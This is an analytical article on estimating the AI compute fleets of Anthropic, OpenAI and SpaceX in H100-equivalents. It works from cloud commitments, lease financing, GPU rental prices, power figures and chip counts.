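Anthropic's large cloud contracts require minimum payments. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the October prospectus, Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google, it must pay the difference, and similar terms apply at Amazon, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

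If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by 2033, it would owe another $14.5 billion. An analyst who converted that $14.5 billion into chip-hours would be counting hours that nobody used. Anthropic can also buy more than the minimum, so the minimum is not an upper limit on its use. Some of the minimum may also be spent on things other than accelerators.

Spread evenly over their terms, the three minimums come to about $33 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing from all its suppliers, or about $22 billion a year. Payments must therefore rise over the life of the contracts, and an even spread would overstate what Anthropic pays in the early years.

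Under its contract with Anthropic, Nscale, a smaller cloud company, can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, up to a total of $44.6 billion. An invoice from Nscale is therefore better evidence of working hardware than a minimum payment to Google.

The SpaceX contracts are the least binding of the large ones. By October they had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. The monthly rate will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can end the contracts with 90 days' notice. Even if Anthropic paid the full rate from the start of December and could not end any of the contracts until the end of June, it would owe about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

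### From $518 billion to $901 billion

Between late September and mid-November 2026, journalists reported very different totals for Anthropic's commitments. The lowest total that includes the Broadcom leases was $518 billion, which Reuters took from a confidential draft of the prospectus. Anthropic redacted its total from the public version filed on 26 October (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*), so outsiders added up the contracts themselves. Later versions included a total. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports one from an updated prospectus, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports the figure in the 10 November amendment.

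| Total | Basis | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September draft, reported by Reuters | Minimums, leases, upper limits and estimates for six partners |
| $542–567 billion | Prospectus, relayed by UA.News | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | 26 October prospectus, added up by Tom's Hardware | All the deals described with an amount, including upper limits and estimates |
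| $895.4 billion | Updated prospectus, relayed by UA.News | Data-centre commitments through 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November amendment, reported by Observer | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure |

The $518 billion is the sum of six amounts listed in the draft: $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft amounts make up 80% of the total, which matches the share that Reuters describes as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

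By the end of October, SpaceX's upper limit had risen by $36 billion, and the minimums for Microsoft and Google had risen by about $17 billion combined. The cloud companies Nscale and Lambda added $86 billion. The rest of the increase, $125–150 billion, was an estimate for TPU capacity that Google and other suppliers would deliver between 2028 and 2031. About half of the rise from $518 billion to $807 billion therefore came from including capacity with no fixed price.

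The November figure excludes such capacity. According to a Barron's article carried by Mint, Anthropic has a further $150–175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar commitments. These are probably the TPU reservations and the AMD deal. Without those two, the October list comes to about $637 billion, so roughly $264 billion of the November total must come from other contracts or from larger commitments under the same ones. Some of that $264 billion is probably for buildings. Every contract on the October list ends by 2036, but Anthropic's commitments run to 2045, which is a more plausible term for a data centre than for a chip.

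The figure of about $450 billion in a Wall Street Journal article quoted by thezvi also uses a narrower definition, which covers cloud agreements but not the Broadcom leases. The $417 billion in the table is harder to explain. UA.News dates those agreements to the end of 2025, but Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, were about $55 billion then and $265.6 billion in mid-2026. Most of the agreements behind the $417 billion therefore probably date from 2026.

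None of these totals measures the chips that Anthropic was using when it filed. Of the $900.9 billion, only $70.7 billion, or 8%, falls due in the year to September 2027. The whole sum would pay for 40 years of computing at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity, which it expected to start coming online in 2027. A signed lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when the owner makes the equipment available, so the largest leases can be missing from it in the year they are announced.

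Anthropic records the expense as capacity becomes available, so its quarterly computing expense is a much better guide to the current fleet than its commitments are. Commitments are more useful for forecasts, though the $70.7 billion is an uncertain guide even to the next year. SpaceX's capacity alone would cost about $37 billion a year once fully delivered, and how much of this counts as a commitment depends on how Anthropic treats the months it can cancel. Anthropic also buys extra capacity at short notice, usually at a higher price, when demand exceeds what it has reserved.

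### When a financing company owns the chips

The Broadcom leases add another company between the chipmaker and the tenant. In June 2026, Broadcom announced a financing platform called AI XPV with two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone. Apollo (2026) put the first transaction at $35 billion, for more than one gigawatt of computing equipment for Anthropic at sites based on Fluidstack, a data-centre operator. Epoch AI describes AI XPV as a dedicated equipment company and says investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to finance the TPU systems.

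According to Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company had agreed to buy racks built around accelerators it had helped design, and to lease them to a customer. On 8 June it arranged for an "investor partner" to take over both the purchase agreements and the leases. The investors' side now pays for the racks and collects the rent for five years. If the customer defaults, Broadcom must cover up to $29 billion of rent, but it can reduce its loss by taking over the lease or arranging a sale of the racks. The guarantee grows as racks go into service and shrinks as the customer pays.

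Broadcom's filing does not name the customer, so a search of its quarterly report for "Anthropic" could miss the deal. The joint press release, issued a day after the arrangement, names Anthropic and describes outside financing for the same kind of equipment. Epoch AI also reports a five-year term for Anthropic's lease, as does Broadcom's filing, so the identification is secure.

Who appears to own the chips depends on which record an analyst consults. The financing company owns the racks, Fluidstack houses them at its sites, and Anthropic decides what they compute. The chips are Google TPUs, but Google doesn't own them, so an estimate that assigned every TPU to Google would count these in the wrong fleet. They might not appear as equipment in the financing company's accounts either. Under US rules, when a lease transfers most of the hardware's value to the tenant, the owner replaces the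 hardware on its balance sheet with the rent it expects to receive. The chips would then appear as an asset only in Anthropic's accounts, although Anthropic had not bought them.

The financing and the rent also cover the same chips. Anthropic's $161.2 billion in lease obligations probably includes the $125.2 billion lease described in Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. The remaining $36 billion is close to the $35 billion of the June transaction. Adding the June financing to the lease total would therefore count more than a gigawatt of hardware twice.

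The same problem arises with a second financing company, which banks and Blackstone agreed in October to fund with $63 billion. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that the company will buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The deal is part of a capacity agreement the companies had already announced, so it probably finances leases already included in the $161.2 billion rather than adding to them.

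Broadcom supports this deal with a different guarantee, which gives it much of the risk of owning the chips even though it does not use them. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion.

Cash payments can also understate how many chips a company leases. Anthropic may cover up to $42 billion of the quarterly payments on its $125.2 billion lease, about a third of the total, by issuing notes to Broadcom that Broadcom could later convert into Anthropic shares. If Anthropic issued the full amount, an analyst who estimated its fleet from its cash rent payments would miss about a third of the chips under that lease.

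## Turning a compute bill into a number of chips

An analyst who has a developer's yearly bill for computing can turn it into a number of chips in four steps. The first is to remove whatever does not pay for chips. The second is to convert the remaining total into a run rate, the yearly pace of spending on the date of interest. The analyst then chooses a price per H100e-hour and divides:

H100e = run rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

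A tenant with a long contract pays for all 8,760 hours in a year, so at $2 per H100e-hour, $1 billion a year pays for about 57,000 H100e. Nearly all the error in this estimate comes from the run rate and the price.

### Cleaning the bill and putting a date on it

Many of the known bills come from press reports about documents that developers showed to investors, so the categories follow the developer's own accounting. For 2024, reporters found that OpenAI counted $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research computing. These add up to $5.8 billion, but OpenAI was spreading the research computing expense over "multiple years", so the $1 billion is only one year's share. Epoch AI assumed two years, which raises research computing to $2 billion and the whole bill to $6.8 billion. If OpenAI used three years, the bill would be $7.8 billion and the chip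 count 15% higher than with two.

The analyst should subtract staff, data and the rent of an empty data centre from the bill, along with any revenue that the developer shares with cloud companies that resell its models. Anthropic shared $360 million of revenue in this way in 2025, according to a report cited by Epoch AI. If the $6.8 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud computing that year includes these payments, leaving them in would inflate the chip count by almost 6%. When a bill has no breakdown, the analyst can leave the extras in and use a slightly higher price to cover them. Subtracting the extras and also using the higher price would remove them twice.

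The date matters more, because a yearly bill, like a yearly depreciation charge, reflects the average number of chips in use during the year rather than the number at year-end. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that pays for an average of 146,000 H100e, well below the number it had at the end of the year.

### Anthropic at the end of 2024

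Epoch AI estimated the year-end number from the bills on either side of it, $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. Spending grew 2.7-fold from one year to the next. If it grew at a steady exponential pace, the run rate at the turn of the year is

*R* = *B* × *g* ÷ (e^*g* − 1)

where *B* is the 2025 bill and *g* is the natural logarithm of the factor by which spending grew during 2025. For 2.7-fold growth, *g* is almost exactly 1, so *R* is 58% of $6.8 billion, or $4.0 billion a year.

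Spending probably did not grow so evenly. In its central case, Epoch AI assumes that the growth rate within 2025 was 1.16 times the average rate between the two years. On that assumption, spending rose about 3.2-fold during 2025, which implies a lower starting level of about $3.6 billion a year. At $1.95 an hour, this gives 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

The table applies the formula to the range of growth rates that Epoch AI considered likely. The third row differs slightly from Epoch AI's figure of 209,000 because that figure is the median of a simulation that varies all the inputs at once.

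| Growth rate within 2025, relative to the average | Growth from start to end of 2025 | Run rate at the end of 2024 | H100e at $1.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5-fold | $4.2 billion | 245,000 |
| 1.0 | 2.7-fold | $4.0 billion | 232,000 |
| 1.16 | 3.2-fold | $3.6 billion | 211,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | $2.9 billion | 171,000 |

The price adds about as much uncertainty to the chip count as the run rate does. Epoch AI's price range of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour gives counts from 272,000 down to 163,000. Its range for the run rate, which also allows for errors of about 20% in each bill, gives counts from 160,000 to 262,000.

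Anthropic's later accounts give some support to the central assumption. The company spent about $3.35 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $13.4 billion. Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year, which would put the annual rate on 1 January at about $11.2 billion. For that date, the 1.16 row gives $11.5 billion and the 1.5 row $13.1 billion. The comparison is rough because "compute and infrastructure" may cover more than the cloud bill that journalists reported.

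The run rate is much easier to estimate from quarterly bills than from an annual one. If spending quadruples over a year, the run rate at the end of the year is 85% above the year's average, but at the end of a quarter it is only 18% above the quarter's average.

The run rate at the end of the latest year is harder to estimate, because there is no later bill to constrain the spending curve. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending kept growing at the same pace through December, the run rate at the end of 2025 was about $24 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, which would put the run rate at the end of 2025 nearer $27 billion. Epoch AI's spending model puts OpenAI's compute on that date at 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

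### Choosing the price

GPU rental prices vary with the length of the commitment, which can range from on-demand hire by the hour to a contract for months or years. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most of the market consists of contracts for at least six months. AI laboratories dominate the four- and five-year contracts, and a single deal often covers 50 megawatts or more, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. An on-demand price is therefore usually too high to use when converting a frontier developer's bill into a number of chips.

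SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists several prices for an H100 in the last quarter of 2024. One-year contracts cost $1.90–2.10 an hour and on-demand rental $2.85–3.15. The firm's composite index, which mixes prices from many sources and gives the most weight to the largest cloud companies, was $3.91. Anthropic's run rate of $3.6 billion would pay for about 204,000 H100e at the one-year price, 136,000 at the on-demand price and 105,000 at the composite index price.

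Posted prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the largest cloud companies list the same GPU at three to six times the lowest price among neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs. Large customers negotiate in private, and SemiAnalysis notes that providers often change their posted prices only after contract prices have moved. SemiAnalysis bases its one-year H100 price on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which it checks against actual transactions. That price is therefore more relevant to a developer's bill than posted prices are, although many developers' contracts run longer than a year.

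Longer contracts tend to be cheaper, but the discount changes with the market. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) reports a one-year offer in China of 87,000 yuan a month for a machine with eight H100s. That was about 15% more than the August price of four- to five-year contracts in the same region, though SMM warns that the terms are not directly comparable. A provider in east China later raised its five-year quote to 84,000 yuan, less than 4% below the one-year offer, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*.

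The price also has to match the date when the developer signed the contract. Suppose a developer agreed in late 2023 to rent 100,000 H100s at $3 an hour and was still paying that rate in October 2025. Its bill would be $2.63 billion a year. An analyst who divided that bill by the one-year contract price of October 2025, about $1.70 an hour, would estimate 176,000 chips. In 2026 the market price rose, so dividing the bill of a developer that had locked in $1.70 by the new price would give too few chips. SemiAnalysis found in spring 2026 that providers were renewing some H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier.

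Custom chips lower the average price. Epoch AI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that a TPUv7 costs its owner 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed. Google can keep part of that saving when it rents TPUs to Anthropic, so Anthropic's discount is uncertain. Epoch AI chose $1.95 per hour for Anthropic in 2024 because one-year H100 rents had fallen to a little over $2 and it expected long contracts and custom chips to lower the price further. It expected extras in the bill to offset part of that reduction.

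If a developer spends half its money on Nvidia chips at $2 per H100e-hour and half on custom chips at $1.20, it pays an average of $1.50 per H100e-hour. This is less than the simple average of the two prices, $1.60, because each dollar buys more hours on the cheaper chips, which gives their price more weight.

Newer Nvidia chips cost more per hour, but most are also faster. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis's three-year contract prices were $1.30 an hour for an H100, $1.60 for an H200, $3.30 for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, while a GB200 or GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100e. All four therefore cost between $1.30 and $1.60 per H100e-hour, and $1.45 is a reasonable middle value for long contracts signed in 2025. An analyst who divides a bill by $3.30 gets GB200-hours and still has to multiply by 2.5 to get H100e-hours.

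### Rents from 2023 to 2026

According to SemiAnalysis's records, the price of a one-year H100 contract fell by more than 40% between late 2023 and October 2025, then recovered much of the loss within six months.

| Period | One-year contract, H100 | On demand, H100 | Composite index, H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | – | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
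| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

Before late 2025, most people in the market expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and GB200, became available. SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal partly to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. Memory prices also rose sharply, making new servers so expensive that some providers delayed or abandoned their plans, and customers competed for the chips already installed.

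Price indices disagree about how much GPU-hour prices rose, and sometimes about whether they rose or fell. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis's one-year price rose by 38% while its composite index hardly moved, probably because posted prices responded slowly. Sarı found that, in the year to May 2026, posted on-demand prices roughly doubled for the newest chips but stayed in a narrow band for the A100, H100 and H200. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), GPU-hour prices rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

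The Russian-language article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that H100 and B200 rents tracked by Ornn fell in the first quarter to about 23% below their January level before recovering. Over roughly the same months, however, SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 price rose by a third. Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 price climbed from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. SemiAnalysis's composite B200 index was $3.68 in April.

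Sources disagree even about the January price of B200s. If $2.31 was about 23% below it, B200s cost around $3 an hour in January, but Digital Citizen gives a January price of just under $5 and a later one of $5.50–5.80. Prices almost doubled if they started at $3, but rose by less than a fifth if they started at just under $5.

By October, Ornn's data showed rents up since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Russian article cites the same firm but gives rises of 143%, 111% and 54%, with 9% for the A100. In Asianet Newsable, 9% to 143% is the range by which rents exceeded the level implied by a straight-line decline over six years. The Russian article probably mistook this for the rise since January, so 35% is the safer figure for the H100.

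Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the indices measure. Silicon Data (2025) adjusts its on-demand indices for location, cluster size and GPU connection type, and publishes separate indices for the largest cloud companies. Few of the rentals these indices cover resemble a frontier developer's long contract. For a bill in 2026, any price from about $1.30 per H100e-hour (a long contract signed in mid-2025) to $2.70 (a one-year contract signed in April 2026) is defensible. That range alone changes the chip count by a factor of two, and developers that needed capacity immediately sometimes paid far more.

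### Testing the method on SpaceX's contracts

The contract between SpaceX and Google allows a direct test, because both the price and the number of chips are public. Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with CPUs, memory and related components, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. That is $11.04 billion a year, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwell GPUs, in which case they would be equivalent to around 280,000 H100s (H100e) and the price would be $4.50 per H100e-hour.

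An analyst who knew only Google's payment and used the 2025 price of $1.45 would estimate 870,000 H100e, about three times the real number. Using the one-year H100 price of April 2026, about $2.40, would reduce the estimate to 525,000, still almost twice the real number.

Google was paying for quick access to computing power, and described the deal as bridge capacity to meet rapidly growing demand for its Gemini Enterprise product. Sean Cray, an analyst at Moody's, says in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that SpaceX can charge a premium to customers who need computing power immediately. The 90-day exit clause may also have raised the price, since SpaceX cannot count on the income for the full term. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found some customers competing to pay Amazon an even higher price, $14 an hour for a single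 B200.

Anthropic's initial contract is a weaker test. At the 2025 price, its $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, would pay for almost 1.2 million H100e. SpaceX had only about 1.4 million in mid-2026 and was training its own model, Grok 5, on some of them, so the true number was almost certainly lower. Colossus 1 supplied about 280,000 H100e, and the companies did not disclose how much Colossus 2 added. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, the Colossus 2 chips were GB200s.

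| Assumption about Anthropic's initial contract | H100e | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 alone | 280,000 | $6.12 |
| The same price as Google | 380,000 | $4.50 |
| 325,000 GPUs in total | About 530,000 | About $3.20 |
| The 2025 price for long contracts | 1,180,000 | $1.45 |

The 325,000 GPUs in the third row come from Quiroz-Gutierrez, who gives no source for the number. If it is right, Anthropic had roughly 100,000 GB200s in Colossus 2 and paid about 30% less per H100e than Google, which would be plausible because most of Anthropic's GPUs were older. But Anthropic may have paid as much as Google or more. The estimated price falls from a maximum of $6.12 with each chip Anthropic had in Colossus 2, and nobody outside the companies can count those chips. The contract is good evidence that Anthropic paid well above 2025 prices, but it can't establish how large the premium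 was.

The later, larger contracts, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, imply a rough minimum price. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will have around 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the two sites to about 2.1 million. Google's share would leave 1.8 million of that total. If Anthropic got all of the remainder and SpaceX kept none, the price would be $2.36 per H100e-hour. At Google's price of $4.50, Anthropic would have about 940,000 H100e. The minimum would be lower if SpaceX supplied chips from other sites or expanded faster than forecast.

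Using a single average price is risky when contract prices differ this much. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 came to almost $10 billion, a pace of about $40 billion a year. At $1.45 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 3.1 million H100e. But a large part of the money went to SpaceX. According to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, and total revenue had grown by 161% in a year. SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. If a quarter of that came in the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic paid SpaceX about $4.2 billion in the same quarter of 2026, more than 40% of its compute bill.

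At $3.20 to $4.50 per H100e-hour, the SpaceX payments would cover 430,000 to 600,000 H100e. The rest of the bill, at $1.45, would cover about 1.8 million. The total would be 2.3 to 2.4 million, compared with 3.1 million if the whole bill were priced at $1.45. The total would be lower still if Anthropic's other suppliers had also raised their prices.

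## Checking the bill against power and chip counts

Using the wrong price can make a chip count wrong by a factor of three, as it would have for Google's contract with SpaceX. Two other methods don't need a price. One estimates the number of chips from the electrical power of the developer's data centres, and the other counts the chips more directly, from vendors' sales, satellite images and company statements.

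### From gigawatts to chips

The power method uses the IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. If a company's figure covers the whole facility, the analyst first divides it by the PUE. At a PUE of 1.25, the computing equipment in a one-gigawatt facility draws 800 megawatts at peak.

The analyst then splits the IT power among the types of chip and calculates, for each type:

H100e = IT power ÷ watts per installed chip × H100e per chip

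An installed chip needs much more power than its own rating, because the processors, memory, fans and network equipment that come with it also draw power. Epoch AI puts an H100 server at 1,275 watts per GPU and adds 14% for computing equipment outside the server, for a total of 1,453 watts per GPU.

| Chip | IT watts per installed chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 688 |
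| GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,211 |
| GB300 | 2,216 | 2.53 | 1,142 |
| Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 754 |

The GB200 is rated at about 1,200 watts, so an analyst who divided by that figure would overestimate the number of chips by 74%. Published totals can lead to the same mistake. In January 2026, Epoch AI's database of chip sales listed more than 15 million H100e and 10 gigawatts worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about 1,500 H100e per megawatt, more than even installed GB200s provide, so the 10 gigawatts probably covers only the chips. Applying that ratio to a developer's IT power would badly overstate its fleet.

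The mix of chips matters almost as much, since a megawatt of GB200s provides 76% more computing than a megawatt of H100s. Developers rarely publish the mix. For OpenAI, which rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year match what Nvidia was selling at the time. It weights the sales by power, so if Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 60% of the new power would go to the 1,500-watt chip.

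### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), put the company's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. She did not say whether these figures cover IT power alone or whole facilities.

Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that the 1.9 gigawatts refers to IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power. Its other reason, given in May 2026, is that this reading agrees better with the estimate from OpenAI's spending. That reason is weaker, because if the 1.9 gigawatts covered whole facilities with a PUE of 1.25, OpenAI would have had about 1.4 million H100e, which is still well inside the range that the spending method allows.

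A simplified calculation converts 1.9 gigawatts of power into H100e, leaving out older A100s and treating all Blackwell chips as GB200s. Epoch AI's mix for the end of 2025 has 1.48 Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) for every Blackwell. The average chip in that mix needs 1,710 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts can power 1.11 million chips. About 663,000 of them are Hoppers and 448,000 are Blackwells, which together equal 1.80 million H100e.

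Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It starts from slightly more power, 1.95 gigawatts, because Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figure is a little more likely to be too low than too high. But it also includes the A100s, and GB300s provide less computing per megawatt than GB200s.

The next table moves one input at a time across Epoch AI's 90% range, with the others held at their central values.

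| Input | Range | H100e at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the 1.9 gigawatts | ±34 megawatts | 1.71–1.77 million |
| IT power or whole facility | 0.73–1.05 times the stated power | 1.28–1.85 million |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | 0.90–1.20 times | 1.51–2.01 million |
| Delay between sale and first use | 2 to 0.5 quarters | 1.44–2.02 million |
| Equipment outside the server | 35% to 0% extra power | 1.47–1.98 million |

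The table includes the delay because it affects the mix of Hoppers and Blackwells. Nvidia began selling Blackwells around the end of 2024, so the longer chips take to reach a data centre, the more of OpenAI's 2025 additions must have been Hoppers. A capacity of 1.9 gigawatts would provide 1.31 million H100e if all the chips were Hoppers, and 2.30 million if they were all GB200s.

Rounding hardly matters for the 2025 power figure, but it matters for earlier years, since an error of 50 megawatts is a quarter of the 2023 figure. Growth in power also understates growth in computing, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years, while its computing grew about 17-fold, from roughly 100,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

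### Counting the chips

Chip counts are most precise when a company states how many chips a site holds and one developer uses all of them. SpaceX's two Colossus sites came close to this at the end of 2025. According to company statements, Colossus 1 held 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, or about 276,000 H100e. A first group of 110,000 GB200s in Colossus 2 added 278,000 H100e. Epoch AI was unsure only about when a second group of the same size opened. Its satellite-based model showed only the first group in January 2026, so Epoch AI gave a one-in-three chance that any of the second was running by New Year. With some rented capacity, the total is 635,000 H100e, and the top of the 90% interval is only 1.3 times the bottom, compared with almost 1.8 times for OpenAI.

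Anthropic's chips are spread over more sites, so adding up the chips at known sites gives only a minimum. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. A site in Mississippi with another 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic too, though the only support cited for that is the view of at least one industry analyst. Neither figure includes the Nvidia GPUs and TPUs that Anthropic rents elsewhere.

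Where no site count exists, analysts divide Nvidia's revenue from AI chips by average prices to estimate the number sold, then allocate the chips among customers. Epoch AI starts from estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and others that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's total revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was about 21%.

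Estimates of Meta's purchases show how imprecise such shares can be. A share of about 11% of the 2.7 million Hoppers that Nvidia sold in 2024 would give Meta roughly 300,000 chips. The research firm Omdia estimated 224,000 for the year, while Meta had announced in January that it planned to buy 340,000. Meta never confirmed whether it reached that number, so even for one of the best-documented buyers, the highest plausible figure is 1.5 times the lowest.

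Vendors' sales figures are less useful for estimating the compute of a company that rents its chips, because the chips OpenAI uses are counted in sales to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The closest to direct evidence is a line in Nvidia's annual report, which mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that contributed meaningfully to Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in the same words. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. That fits the report's wording, but a much smaller or larger share would too.

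### Chips that are sold but not yet running

A vendor's sales also include chips that nobody is using yet. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the hardware, often to a server manufacturer rather than to the data centre's owner. Someone then has to assemble, ship and install the servers. Epoch AI assumes a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter as the central value.

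The evidence for this is thin. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Those figures exclude the time a chip spends with the server manufacturer. A single problem can also delay a whole generation of chips. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200s for months after cloud companies had received them. Long delays across the industry probably can't last, though, because customers would eventually stop buying chips they couldn't install.

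Even a short lag matters when the stock is growing fast. If the stock of chips multiplies by *g* each year and the lag is *L* years, the share of chips sold that are running is *g*^(−*L*). Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, 74% of the chips sold are running if the lag is one quarter, and 55% if it is two. Epoch AI estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if the lag was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

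Applying the same lag to every chip underestimates how many are running. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest go straight into use. If the stock triples each year, 56% of the chips sold are running at any time, but assuming a one-year lag for all of them would give only 33%.

### OpenAI's spending and its power

For OpenAI, the spending and power methods agree closely at the end of 2025 but less well a year earlier.

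| | From spending (90% interval) | From power (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |

They therefore disagree about growth. OpenAI's fleet grew 3.2-fold during 2025 by the first method and 4.5-fold by the second.

If OpenAI's spending grew steadily between the 2024 and 2025 bills, its annual run rate at the end of 2024 was about $10.2 billion. The two methods would then match if its 384,000 H100e cost an average of $3.03 an hour each. One-year H100 contracts cost $2.65–3.30 an hour in late 2023, so the gap would close if OpenAI was still paying those rates for many of its chips. For the end of 2025, a run rate of $24–27 billion and 1.74 million H100e give $1.57–1.77 an hour, close to the price of long contracts that year. High prices in old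 contracts are therefore a plausible explanation for the 2024 gap, but a lower run rate would also explain it.

Epoch AI relies on the power estimate for both years because OpenAI disclosed its power at the end of each year, and estimating from the annual bills requires more assumptions.

### Did Anthropic have 42% of OpenAI's compute, or 75%?

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. But a memo that OpenAI sent to its investors in April 2026 put Anthropic's power for 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

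Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic is based on that memo. The model takes a central value of 1.38 gigawatts and assumes that Trainium2 chips used 52% of it. The rest, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, provides about 977 H100e per megawatt. The average across all chips is 865 H100e per megawatt, for a total of 1.19 million H100e (90% interval 842,000 to 1.72 million). The estimate is far more sensitive to the power figure than to the chip mix. Varying only the power across its range of 0.99 to 1.89 gigawatts gives 860,000 to 1.63 million H100e, while raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million.

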